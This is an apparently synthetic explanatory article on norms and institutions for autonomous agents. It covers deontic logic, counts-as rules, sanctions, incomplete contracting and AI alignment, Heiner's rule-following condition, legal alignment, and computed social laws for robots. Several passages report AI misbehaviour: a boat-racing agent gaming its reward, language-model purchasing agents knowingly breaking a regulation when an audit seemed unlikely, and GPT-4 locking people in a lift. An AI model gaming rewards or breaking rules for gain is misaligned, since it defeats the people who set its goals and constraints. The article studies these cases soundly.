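# Norms and Institutions as Guidance for Autonomous Agents with Incomplete Knowledge

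## What norms and institutions are, and what an agent may not know

A normative multi-agent system is a group of robots or programs whose behaviour depends partly on explicit norms, which are standards for what members must, may or must not do. Computer scientists have studied such systems since the 1990s, mostly for settings where nobody controls all the members and no member knows everything about the situation. In these settings, the norms provide knowledge that a single robot or program lacks.

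Suppose a delivery robot is starting its first day in a hospital, where it will bring medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. The manufacturer supplied a floor plan, a camera and route-finding software, but not the information that beds have priority in the corridors, that the east lift is reserved for the surgical teams until noon, or that a box of morphine left on a ward counter does not yet count as delivered. The nurses know all this. The robot could perhaps discover it by trial and error, but errors in a hospital can have serious consequences, and somebody has probably written most of it down.

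### The agent and its norms

The robot is an agent, meaning a program or machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions towards goals. It repeatedly takes in camera images and other readings (its percepts), updates its stored picture of the building, selects an action and carries it out.

Many agents in this literature follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes beliefs as what the agent has picked up from observation or from other agents, desires as the goals it would like to bring about, and intentions as the goals and plans it is currently working on. The hospital robot might believe that the east lift is running, want a box of insulin to reach ward 4, and have several stored plans for getting there. It checks each plan's conditions against its beliefs and adopts one plan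 as its intention. If the lift breaks down, the robot updates its belief and switches to a plan that uses the ramp.

That comparison leaves out what the robot ought to do. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, a collection of chapters from a research seminar, point out that the BDI model has no built-in way to represent social attitudes. A plain BDI robot takes the east lift at ten in the morning because the lift works and the route is short. A norm-aware agent can also take in a stated norm and use it when choosing what to do. According to *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), such an agent should identify the relevant norms, detect compliance and violation, and decide whether to follow or break a norm in view of the consequences. Agents in this field can usually break norms, and researchers treat that possibility as part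 of what makes something a norm.

Norms come in three basic forms. An obligation requires the robot to do something, such as deliver the insulin within thirty minutes. A permission allows it to do something, such as ride the service lift. A prohibition forbids it to do something, such as enter an isolation room. Philosophers call these notions deontic, from a Greek word for what is binding. Most norms also have a condition. For example, the rule about the east lift applies only before noon.

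### Brute facts and institutional facts

A nurse at ward 4 holds a badge against the robot's reader, and the reader beeps. This is a brute fact, a physical event that a chip can register. Under the hospital's rules, this event also counts as the ward accepting the medicines and taking over responsibility for them from the pharmacy. That is an institutional fact, which a camera cannot detect.

The philosopher John Searle linked the two kinds of fact with counts-as rules of the form "A counts as B in context C". *Governing Governance* (King, 2016), a doctoral thesis on how to regulate the people who write regulations, builds a formal framework on these rules. In the hospital, A is the badge touching the reader, B is acceptance of the delivery, and C is that the badge belongs to a nurse on duty in that ward. A porter's badge produces the same beep but does not count as acceptance.

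Institutional facts can count as further institutional facts. In King's example, a piece of marked paper counts as money, which in turn gives its holder the ability to buy things. These chains keep norms short. A hospital's norm against robots leaving controlled drugs unattended can be one line long, because separate counts-as rules determine which boxes contain controlled drugs.

The porter lacks institutional power, the capacity to bring about an institutional fact. Andrighetto and colleagues repeat an example that shows how power differs from permission. A church instructs its priests not to marry a couple of mixed religion unless the two promise to raise their children in the church's faith. A priest who performs the ceremony without the promise acts without permission and may be reprimanded, but the couple are still married. By contrast, perhaps no rule forbids a porter to touch the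 reader, but doing so does not change who is responsible for the drugs.

### A second thing to sense

An institution here is a coherent set of norms external to the agents, together with a record of the current normative state, which covers who must do what, by when, and who has broken which norm. The hospital's delivery rules and the record that goes with them make up an institution, whereas the hospital itself is an organisation.

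In the lecture *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (not the 2013 collection of the same title), De Vos (2025) draws an ordinary agent with one arrow for sensing the environment and another for acting on it. The diagram of a norm-regulated agent adds an institution beside the environment, and the agent senses both.

For example, the pharmacy might release the insulin at 10:00, which adds to the record an obligation for the robot to deliver it before 10:30. The robot reads that entry much as it reads its camera. When the nurse's badge touches the reader at 10:20, the institution registers the event, applies the counts-as rule, records the acceptance, deletes the obligation and adds a new one to return the cool box by noon. The robot finds the new obligation the next time it reads the record. If 10:30 had come before the badge touched the reader, the institution would have recorded a violation.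 De Vos writes obligations this way, as an act, a deadline and the violation that follows if the deadline passes.

For all of this, the robot needs access to the record and some way of comparing the entries with its plans, but no theory of hospital management. It does then depend on one more source of information, which can be late or wrong like any other sensor.

### Six gaps in the robot's knowledge

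The most familiar gap in an agent's knowledge is what other agents will do. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Each could pass on either side, and neither can inspect the other's software. If a rule requires all traffic to keep right, they can pass without negotiating. De Vos lists reducing uncertainty, creating expectations and simplifying decisions among the benefits of institutions.

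A keep-right rule, however, specifies only what the other robot ought to do. The robot may also not know who will comply. Visitors drift to the left, and a cheaper robot from another supplier may ignore corridor rules altogether. An agent will have collisions if it assumes full compliance, and it gets no benefit from the rule if it assumes none. It needs to estimate compliance from its own observations or from a monitor, the part of an institution that observes actions and decides whether an agent broke a norm.

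A newcomer may also not know which rules are in force. Kampik and colleagues describe a vaccination campaign in which a patient belongs to a clinic in one country and wants the injection near home in another. The vaccination centre has to combine policies from several organisations and resolve inconsistencies between them. The eligibility rules can also change whenever a new variant appears, so rules built into an agent in advance would soon be out of date. Andrighetto and colleagues list as an open problem how a system should treat an agent that did not know about a norm, given that outsiders often cannot check what the agent knew.

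Even a robot with the complete rulebook in memory may not know two other things. The first is what its own act counts as. If it sets the morphine on the counter and leaves, that could count as delivering it, abandoning a controlled drug, or nothing significant. The second is whether a rule's condition holds. The rule "Keep out while the patient is in isolation" is clear, but the door is shut and the sign on it may be from yesterday. An institution can settle the first question much more easily than the second, because its own rules determine what an act counts as. It has only other people's reports to tell it whether the patient is still in isolation.

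The hardest gap in an agent's knowledge concerns situations that nobody foresaw. For example, a fire alarm might stop the lifts while the robot is carrying blood for an operation, and no rule covers the case. The existing norms are only indirect evidence of what the designer would have wanted, which depends on the designer's purposes. They can be useful evidence if they come with reasons. Andrighetto and colleagues observe that norms usually promote some underlying value, and that a ranking of values can decide between conflicting norms. A robot that could consult such a ranking, with patient safety above punctuality, would have much more to reason from than one with only a list of prohibitions.

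### Blocking an act or punishing it

If the hospital wants robots to stay out of the isolation rooms, it can fit locks that no robot can open. This is regimentation, which means making a forbidden act impossible. The hospital can instead detect robots that go in and respond afterwards, which is enforcement. The response is typically a sanction, a penalty for the agent that broke the norm.

Regimentation is probably the safer option for an isolation room, but King gives two reasons against relying on it everywhere. It presupposes that someone can build the barrier or program the agent directly, and it leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. Andrighetto and colleagues add that some norms are hard to regiment because of their form. A railway can enforce "do not travel without a ticket" with a barrier, although a determined passenger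 can still break through it. Obligations rarely allow anything similar. Doors cannot make a robot deliver insulin, and if a designer could force the delivery, the robot would no longer be an autonomous agent.

Enforcement leaves the choice with the agent, and usually requires further norms for dealing with violations. In King's version of the railway, a passenger without a ticket owes a fine, and the guard removes from the train anyone who refuses to pay. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) likens sanctions to fines that reduce agents' resources but preserve their autonomy. Such sanctions work only if the loss affects the agent's choices. A hospital might send an offending robot to the back of the queue for the lift, but a robot whose planner takes no account of queues will offend again. Andrighetto and colleagues note that introducing a financial penalty may even increase violations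 among people, because it destroys the moral reason to comply.

Norms also have to be enforced, though not necessarily by a central authority. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) proposes that agents supervise one another. Each agent must then be able to recognise a violation, choose a sanction that suits the situation and apply it, which is demanding for a delivery robot.

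The choice between locks and fines reflects what De Vos calls a "fundamental tension" between agents and organisations. Agents pursue their own objectives and take up a role in an organisation if it serves them. The organisation has its own purpose and exists independently of the agents that fill its roles. For example, the robot's supplier may earn money per delivery and tune the robot for short routes, while the hospital wants quiet corridors at night. The conflict is sharpest in an open system, which agents built by different parties may enter and leave, because the hospital cannot count on seeing or changing how a visiting robot plans. Regimentation settles the conflict in the hospital's favour wherever a barrier is feasible, whereas enforcement penalises disobedience and leaves the robot's planner to weigh the penalty against the benefit of disobeying.

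### When the norms are silent

No set of norms covers every situation. For example, on the way to ward 4, the robot finds a linen trolley across the corridor. It could push the trolley aside, but there is no norm about trolleys.

By default, a set of norms can either allow whatever it does not forbid or treat whatever it does not permit as a violation. English public law uses both defaults. The judge Sir John Laws wrote that a citizen may do anything the law does not forbid, whereas a public body may do only what the law allows. InstAL, a language for writing institutions that programs can consult, uses the stricter default. Padget, Elakehal and colleagues (2016) explain in *InstAL* that any event that occurs without permission produces a violation, while an event that occurs without institutional power leaves the record unchanged.

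The robot's position in the corridor depends heavily on the default:

| What the robot does | If silence means "allowed" | If silence means "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|
| Rides the service lift, which a norm permits | No violation | No violation |
| Enters an isolation room, which a norm forbids | Violation | Violation |
| Pushes the trolley aside and delivers on time | No violation | Violation |
| Waits behind the trolley until 10:40 | Violation: missed deadline | Violation: missed deadline |

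Under the strict default, the robot breaks a rule whatever it does if the trolley stays where it is. The fault lies with whoever imposed the obligation to deliver without permitting the means. Such mistakes are easy to make, because whoever writes the rules must remember to permit every ordinary act, including rolling, beeping and recharging. Under the lenient default, the robot pushes the trolley and arrives on time. This is fine if the trolley carries linen, but if it carries resuscitation equipment that staff expect to find where they left it, someone could die because the rules didn't prohibit moving it. Gaps in a strict rulebook tend to show up quickly, as stalled robots and many trivial violations, while gaps in a lenient one can stay hidden until something goes wrong.

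Logicians have refined the notion of permission for this reason. Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues (2025), in *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators*, distinguish explicit permissions, which a designer has stated, from implicit ones, which follow logically from the stated ones, and tacit ones, where there is simply no prohibition. Their test case is a mobile robot at a road junction that is explicitly allowed to cross on green, and to cross on green or flashing orange if no vehicle is coming from the right. From these allowances they derive permission to cross on green, and permission to cross when the light is not red and no vehicle is coming from the right. Flashing orange alone does not give permission, so the robot must also know whether a vehicle is coming.

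Neither allowance mentions a red light, so no permission to cross on red follows from them. Under the definitions Ciabattoni and colleagues use, no prohibition follows either, so crossing on red is tacitly permitted. They therefore warn that an agent should not act on a tacit permission alone. Their logic assumes that the robot has complete information, and they leave the case of a robot that cannot make out the colour of the light to future work.

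### Where the field came from

The field's oldest source is deontic logic, the study of valid reasoning about obligation and permission. Georg Henrik von Wright published its first plausible system in 1951. It appeals to computer scientists because it separates what ought to be the case from what is the case, so a program can represent a broken rule without contradicting itself. In a 1993 passage quoted in *Normative Systems*, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot argued that law and computer systems belong together at a suitable level of abstraction.

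The concept of an institution comes from economics. King traces it to Douglass North, who saw institutions as rules that regulate behaviour through rewards and punishments, and to Elinor Ostrom, who defined them as the prescriptions people use to organise repeated, structured interaction.

Agent researchers took up these ideas in the 1990s, when they began to design for agents they could not control individually. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a simulated market, begins its history with the social laws that Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz described in 1995. A designer imposes these constraints in advance to prevent coordination failures, but leaves each agent free in other respects. Electronic institutions followed, including a software version of a Spanish fish auction, and kept the rules of interaction separate from the agents' inner workings. By the mid-2000s,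 researchers were treating norms as explicit objects that agents could reason about. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the older systems, whose designers wrote norms in formal logic so that they could verify behaviour mathematically, with language-model agents, which receive many of their norms as ordinary sentences in a prompt and absorb others in training. Writing norms as ordinary sentences saves designers from translating them into logic, but does not allow the same mathematical verification.

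Anyone who builds such a system still has several choices to make. The norms may come from a designer before any agent moves, from an authority that can amend them while the system runs, or from the habits of a community. They may be stored in each agent's program or in an institution that the agents consult, and they may be written in logic or in English. The system may prevent forbidden acts or only penalize them, and its monitor may see all or only part of what happens. The builder must also decide how agents should treat acts that no norm mentions. These choices constrain one another. For example, a hospital that locks every forbidden door has little need to monitor those doors, but if it relies on sanctions instead, it can do nothing about the violations its monitor misses.

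## Incomplete instructions: the proposal to fill the gaps from law and custom

Giving instructions to a robot is a lot like writing a contract. In both cases, the writer describes some of the results they want and leaves out the rest, often without noticing. Economists and lawyers have studied this problem in contracts for decades, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this research to artificial agents. They propose that a robot should fill gaps in its instructions the way people fill gaps in contracts, by looking to the surrounding law and custom.

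### Why contracts have gaps

Economists call the person who wants a task done the principal, and the person who does it the agent. A contract would align the two perfectly if it specified the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but people can hardly ever write such a complete contingent contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably don't intend the farmer to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas, but the promise doesn't mention either case.

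Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the hurricane. Others save money, since a clause for every kind of bad weather could cost more in legal fees than the peas are worth. Parties also leave out what a court could not verify, such as how carefully the farmer watered the field. Sometimes they leave a gap because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a judge decide. A party with private information may not mention a contingency because doing so would reveal that information.

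### How courts and custom fill them

In 1863, an English court had to decide who was in breach of contract after a music hall burned down. The hire contract had no clause about fire. The court held that both parties' duties depended on the hall's continued existence, although neither had written this down. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, cite this case alongside a 1990 Ohio case in which the court supplied a price because the list that the contract relied on was no longer published.

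Lawyers call such additions implied terms. Custom supplies them too, and people enforce them with or without a court. A worker who breaks an implied term may have to pay damages, lose future business, face criticism or feel ashamed. Because both parties know this and can roughly predict how others would judge a dispute, they can accept an incomplete contract. The principal expects the worker to handle surprises sensibly, and the worker expects that nobody will hold her to unreasonable duties, such as finishing the job after the principal has locked her out.

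### Reward functions have the same gaps

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. A program then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. OpenAI once rewarded such a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The program learned to score highly by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race.

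Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for incomplete contracts with reasons for faulty rewards. Designers cannot think of everything, engineering time is expensive, and nobody yet knows how to turn some goals into a signal a program can learn from. Designers may also release a system early and plan to revise its rewards later. Gaps in rewards are worse for the robot, however, because a reward function still returns a number, typically zero, for whatever its designer forgot, whereas a gap in a contract leaves a question open for someone to settle.

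A designer who knows which goal is missing cannot always add it. Economists have shown that strong incentives for a measurable task can draw effort away from one that is hard to measure. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, a self-driving car is easy to reward for arriving quickly but hard to reward for accommodating other drivers, so the designer may have to weaken the reward for speed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would require the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

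### The boxes and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example comes from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When its owner puts it to work, a vase of water stands in its path.

Suppose the robot earns one point per box and can move 60 boxes an hour by the direct route, or 50 if it goes around the vase. Breaking the vase loses it no points, so the robot takes the direct route and knocks the vase over.

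Now suppose that a human worker earns one dollar per box under a contract that doesn't mention vases either. She walks around the vase because she understands that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel incompetent. If these consequences would be as bad for her as losing $40, the direct route nets her $20 in the first hour and the detour $50.

The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but next week the obstacle might be a laptop. A penalty for changing anything in the room would cover both, but it would also penalize moving the boxes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then imagine that the worker has a deadline she can meet only by knocking over the vase, or that the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it would anger the gods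 and reduce their own chances of recovery. The physical scene is the same in each case, but people would judge the breakage differently.

For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want the robot to predict whether the community would condemn an act in the circumstances, and to count predicted condemnation against the act. They do not want designers to load the community's norms into the robot, which they consider as hopeless as writing a complete contract. People who cannot tell how others would judge an act can turn to lawyers and courts. The paper leaves open whether robots would need special institutions for this purpose.

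The paper gives no formula for the penalty, but the simplest would multiply the probability of condemnation by a fixed weight. If the robot estimates that condemnation is 80% likely and the weight is 50 points, the direct route is worth 60 − 40 = 20 points, and the robot takes the detour. If the boxes hold urgent medical equipment, the probability might fall to 5%. The direct route would then be worth 60 − 2.5 = 57.5 points, and the robot would take it and break the vase.

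However, somebody has to choose the weight. With a weight of 10 points instead of 50, the robot breaks an ordinary vase, because 60 − 8 = 52 is still more than 50. The robot can learn from the community's reactions that breaking the vase is wrong, but not how many boxes to give up to avoid breaking it. Human workers get something like a weight from their upbringing, which teaches them to feel guilt and shame. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see an assigned loss as the natural counterpart in a machine, since fines and lost business are hard to apply to a robot.

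They also distinguish this from learning what an individual wants. A robot that had learned only its owner's preferences would break somebody else's vase if its owner didn't mind. The robot has to learn a pattern in how a group behaves. Later researchers have built experiments in which agents learn norms from a community's sanctions. The 2018 paper is a conjecture and a research agenda, and does not include a working robot.

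### When a rule beats the agent's own judgement

If a robot could judge every case on its merits, it might seem to have no use for a fixed rule such as "always go around obstacles". The economist Ronald Heiner showed in 1983 why it might still do better with the rule. In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, Heiner argued that agents who often misread their situation gain from restricting what they allow themselves to do. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, gives a short derivation of the condition, which here decides whether the robot should ever depart from the rule. It uses five quantities:

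- p is the probability that departing from the rule is right in a given case.
- r is the probability that the robot departs when it should.
- w is the probability that the robot departs when it should not.
- g is the gain from a right departure, compared with following the rule.
- l is the loss from a wrong departure, compared with following the rule.

Right departures bring an average gain of p × r × g per case, and wrong ones an average loss of (1 − p) × w × l. Allowing departures pays only if the gain is larger than the loss. Rearranging gives Heiner's reliability condition:

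r/w > (l/g) × (1 − p)/p

Suppose that exceptions are right one time in ten and that gains equal losses. The right-hand side is then 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the robot must be more than nine times as likely to make an exception when it should as when it should not. The table shows three robots that each make 1,000 trips, with one point at stake on each trip. An exception is right on 100 of those trips.

| Departs when it should (r) | Departs when it should not (w) | r/w | Right departures | Wrong departures | Result compared with the rule |
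|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 16 | 80 | 45 | +35 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 80 | 90 | −10 |
| 95% | 12% | 7.9 | 95 | 108 | −13 |

The last robot spots exceptions best but gets the worst result, because ordinary cases are so common that even a modest rate of false alarms does more harm than nearly perfect detection prevents. When the stakes are equal, the condition is met if more than half of a robot's departures are justified.

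The stakes matter as much as how often exceptions occur. If a wrong departure does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold rises to 45, and a robot that catches 90% of exceptions should be free to depart only if it does so wrongly in fewer than 2% of ordinary cases. But if a right departure saves a patient and a wrong one breaks a vase, the good might be 90 times the harm, which lowers the threshold to 0.1. The robot should then be free to depart even if it can barely tell the cases apart. Heiner's condition therefore supports strict rules where exceptions are rare and mistakes are harmful, but not everywhere.

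A robot can also ask which situation it is in. In a 1991 working paper, Langlois and Thomas Miceli consider an agent that can find this out before it acts, at a cost c. If acting correctly is worth P and acting wrongly is worth nothing, asking yields P − c. A rule that is right 90% of the time yields 0.9P on average, so asking beats the rule when c is less than 0.1P. Judgement beats the rule only if it is right more than 90% of the time. A robot that can phone the nurse at almost no cost should therefore often do so.

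Heiner also claimed that greater uncertainty makes behaviour more predictable, because agents fall back on simple rules. Langlois and Miceli accept this only in part. In their most plausible scenario, agents follow rules in very stable surroundings, where one act is nearly always right, and in very volatile ones, where they can no longer assess the situation. When volatility is moderate, they do better by adapting.

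A fixed rule also helps other people plan, as the keep-right rule for corridors does. The condition accounts for this advantage only if g and l include effects on other people. Langlois and Miceli point to courts that follow precedent, which lets people predict the legal consequences of their actions and plan accordingly. However, a fixed rule excludes some acts that would help in rare situations, such as breaking the vase to reach the trauma patients.

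### Can an agent find the missing terms?

The proposal requires agents to work out what a contract or instruction implies. Many legal scholars doubt that even judges can do this. On their view, the rest of a contract provides little evidence about a missing term, so a judge who fills the gap draws on standard legal defaults or personal policy preferences. A robot that consulted such a judge would learn little about what its designer wanted.

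Arbel and Hoffman tested this view in 2026. They took real contracts, removed a term that the parties had negotiated, described an event that would trigger it, and asked readers to predict the missing term. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Law students did barely better, and experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time. Large language models, given only the rest of the contract, were right 88% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two-thirds of the models' success to general expectations about such deals and a third to the particular contract. When they rewrote contracts to favour the other side, the models' predictions shifted accordingly.

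The models were nearly always right when the parties had chosen a commercially normal term, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen an unusual one. Heiner's condition can be applied to these figures. Suppose that one contract in ten contains an unusual term and that the stakes are equal. With r at 0.6, a model does better than the rule "assume the usual term" if it wrongly predicts an unusual term in fewer than one in fifteen ordinary contracts. The near-perfect results on normal terms suggest that the models would meet this condition.

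This is strong evidence that text implies more than many lawyers assumed. However, the parties had thought of every term that Arbel and Hoffman removed. They argue that the result probably extends to terms the parties might have written but didn't. This is plausible, but their method cannot test it, because when nobody foresaw the hurricane, there is no original clause to check a prediction against.

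An agent also has to predict how other people would read a rule, and reasonable readers differ. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 was told it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, whose First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe and later released them because further confinement might do more harm than good, and both decisions were defensible readings of the First Law.

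Courts can limit such disagreement by following earlier decisions, ranking some laws above others, using standard principles of interpretation and setting aside readings that no reasonable person would accept. He and colleagues built computational versions of two legal remedies. One rewrites an ambiguous rule until interpreters disagree less, much as a government agency turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. The other specifies which method of interpretation to use. On 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, both remedies made a panel of interpreters significantly more consistent. Consistency helps an agent that has to predict a verdict, although a panel can also agree on a bad reading.

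### Where law and custom run out

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), including Gillian Hadfield, give the most extensive recent defence of law as guidance for AI agents in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They propose that AI systems should comply with the law, borrow its methods of interpretation, and operate within structures modelled on legal ones. For example, an agent building a website would check each image's licence before using it. An agent given the vague instruction to "respect privacy" would consult similar earlier cases and consider the instruction's purpose before unmasking an anonymous account. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, sometimes requires them to ask for clarification. This fits Langlois and Miceli's result that asking is often better than guessing.

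Kolt and colleagues concede that law has gaps and ambiguities of its own. They reply that any rules written in ordinary language, including the documents that AI companies write for their models, have the same problem. Law at least has procedures for dealing with it, such as precedent and rules about who may change the rules. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers company documents, but it doesn't help a robot that must decide now what to do about a vase when no court has considered the question.

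Much harmful conduct is legal, so Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a lower bound, necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's version is broader because it includes custom as well as law, but custom is harder to look up. Strict compliance can be harmful too. The law excuses some violations in emergencies, and civil disobedience has sometimes made societies better. An agent that could never break a law would have neither option. To break laws on its own judgement, an agent would first have to satisfy something like Heiner's condition.

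*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) raises a more basic objection. An agent that follows the letter of the law can exploit loopholes. To follow its spirit, the agent has to infer the purpose behind each rule, which brings back the problem law was supposed to avoid, that of specifying human values. The 2018 proposal escapes part of this objection, because an agent can check its predictions of what a community would condemn against people's reactions. But the agent would also reproduce the community's prejudices. Kolt and colleagues list how to treat unjust laws among the field's open questions.

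It is also unclear which law an agent should follow. An agent may run on servers in one country for a user in another while affecting people in a third, and the three countries' laws may conflict. Law may also change too slowly. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that law tends to react to new technology after the fact, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will simply adapt to superintelligent systems.

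### From knowing a rule to obeying it

According to *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), most tests of AI agents measure whether the agent completed its task, and existing tests do not systematically measure whether it respected legal constraints along the way.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports such a test on twelve language models, ten of them with openly available weights. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. The model's instructions included a state regulation on large purchases. Across all the wordings and fines tested, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%.

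When the models were told that the regulation required certified suppliers, with no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve complied every time. When they were told only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases, compliance ranged from 100% for one model to 19% for another. They then had to infer what they ought to do, as with an implied term, and several did not choose a certified supplier.

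Okamoto and colleagues then restored the clear requirement and added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Five models still complied every time, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. The fine equaled the saving from breaking the rule, so with an audit unlikely, breaking it saved money on average.

This is a problem for any design that weighs predicted condemnation against the value of the task, because the agent will do the condemned act whenever the task is worth more. The designer could instead forbid condemned acts, but the robot would then have to leave the vase standing while the trauma patients waited. Few of the violations that Okamoto and colleagues recorded were due to ignorance of the rule. In 96% of more than 6,000 cases, the regulation appeared in the model's stated reasoning, but the model still bought from an uncertified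 supplier.

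## Social laws for mobile robots: rules computed before anyone moves

In the early 1990s, Stanford was planning a building that would house a hundred or so mobile robots. Members of the department would each program their own robot, much as they used their own workstations, so nobody programming one robot would know what the others would do. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) started from this case and asked what a designer could decide before any robot moved.

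They rejected two obvious arrangements. In the first, a single programmer would write the software for all hundred robots, but would have to revise it whenever a robot joined or left. In the second, the robots would resolve conflicts as they arose, by negotiating or appealing to a central controller. With so many robots, the controller might be overloaded, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step. A keep-right rule, like the one for the hospital corridors, requires neither a controller nor negotiation, provided everyone follows it.

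### What makes a social law useful

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, a robot is always in one of a finite number of states and repeatedly chooses an action. A constraint pairs an action with a condition and forbids the action in every state where the condition holds. "Do not turn left when the light is red" is a constraint. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action.

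The result of a robot's action depends partly on the other robots, whose plans it doesn't know. The model therefore gives each action a set of possible next states, and that set depends on the law in force. Without traffic rules, a car that turns left at a junction may end up round the corner or in a collision. If everyone obeys suitable rules, the collision is no longer possible, so the driver can make the turn without knowing where the other cars are going.

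A stricter law never adds outcomes to the set and often removes some, which makes planning easier. But it also removes actions the robot might have needed. For example, a law against all movement would prevent every collision but would also stop the robots from making deliveries.

To exclude such laws, the designer marks certain states as focal, which means a robot may have to get from any of them to any other. A legal plan assigns each state an action that the law allows there. A social law is useful if, for every pair of focal states, some legal plan guarantees that the robot gets from the first to the second, whatever the other robots do within the law. The route may depend on what happens along the way.

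### Why useful laws are hard to find

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but in the worst cases the time that known methods need to find one grows extremely fast as the number of states increases.

The proof shows where the difficulty comes from by translating a standard logic puzzle into the problem of choosing a social law. The puzzle is to choose truth values that make every clause in a list true, where a typical clause is "x or y or not-z". In the translation, a robot must pass through a row of states, one per clause, and each action stands for x, not-x, y and so on. The x action moves the robot forward only if the law forbids the not-x action. Choosing what to forbid is then the same as choosing truth values, and a prohibition that lets the robot past one clause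 may block it at another much further along.

Shoham and Tennenholtz did not consider the result entirely negative, because a designer has to solve the problem only once, before the robots start. They also looked for restrictions that make the problem solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states, n.

Limiting the number of transitions that can change any given state to about log n is not enough by itself. The problem becomes polynomial if three more conditions hold:

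- The number of focal states stays below a fixed limit.
- Between any two focal states, there is a legal plan that always passes through the same sequence of states.
- There is also such a plan that is short, with a number of steps on the order of log n / log log n.

If the designer drops any of the three conditions, the problem is NP-complete again. The last condition is severe, since it allows a robot with a million states only about five steps, up to a constant factor.

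The other restriction is easier to accept. Engineers usually build robots from components, such as a drive, a turning mechanism and an arm, and few laws affect any one of them. For example, a law about shutting windows doesn't affect where the robot is. If a robot has about log n components with a few possible values each, and only a fixed number of laws matter to each component, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states. However, the number of states doubles with every additional two-valued component, so thirty such components give more than a billion states.

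Later research has not made the general problem easier. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) reports that variants of the problem range from NP-complete to harder than exponential time, depending on what is being regulated and in which logic. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that deriving norms from logs of a system's behaviour is also NP-complete.

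### Traffic on a four-by-four grid

For their main example, Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote the laws by hand. The setting is an idealised warehouse, an n-by-n grid of squares, where n is even. At each tick of a shared clock, a robot stays put or moves to a neighbouring square. Two robots collide if they are on the same square. Destinations arrive at random times, and a robot has to reach each one but need not stop there.

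The first law is for robots that cannot sense one another. Every robot must keep moving along a single loop through all the squares. On a grid four squares wide, the loop visits them in this order and then returns from 16 to 1:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 (top) | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Row 3 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

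Suppose two robots start on squares 3 and 8. One tick later they are on 4 and 9, and they always stay five squares apart. Robots that start on different squares therefore never share a square. They also cannot meet head-on, because the loop runs one way. Each robot needs to know only its own row and column.

The law makes many journeys longer. A robot on square 1 could reach square 16, directly above it, in one step if it were alone, but under the law it must go round the loop, which takes 15 steps. A trip from square 1 to square 4 takes three steps with or without the law. Averaged over all pairs of different squares, a trip takes 8 steps under the law and 2⅔ for a robot alone on the grid, so the law triples the average journey. For a grid n squares wide, the ratio is 3n/4, so on a grid 100 squares wide the average journey is 75 times as long as it would be for a robot alone. Shoham and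 Tennenholtz state the bound as O(n²), meaning that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the square of the grid's width.

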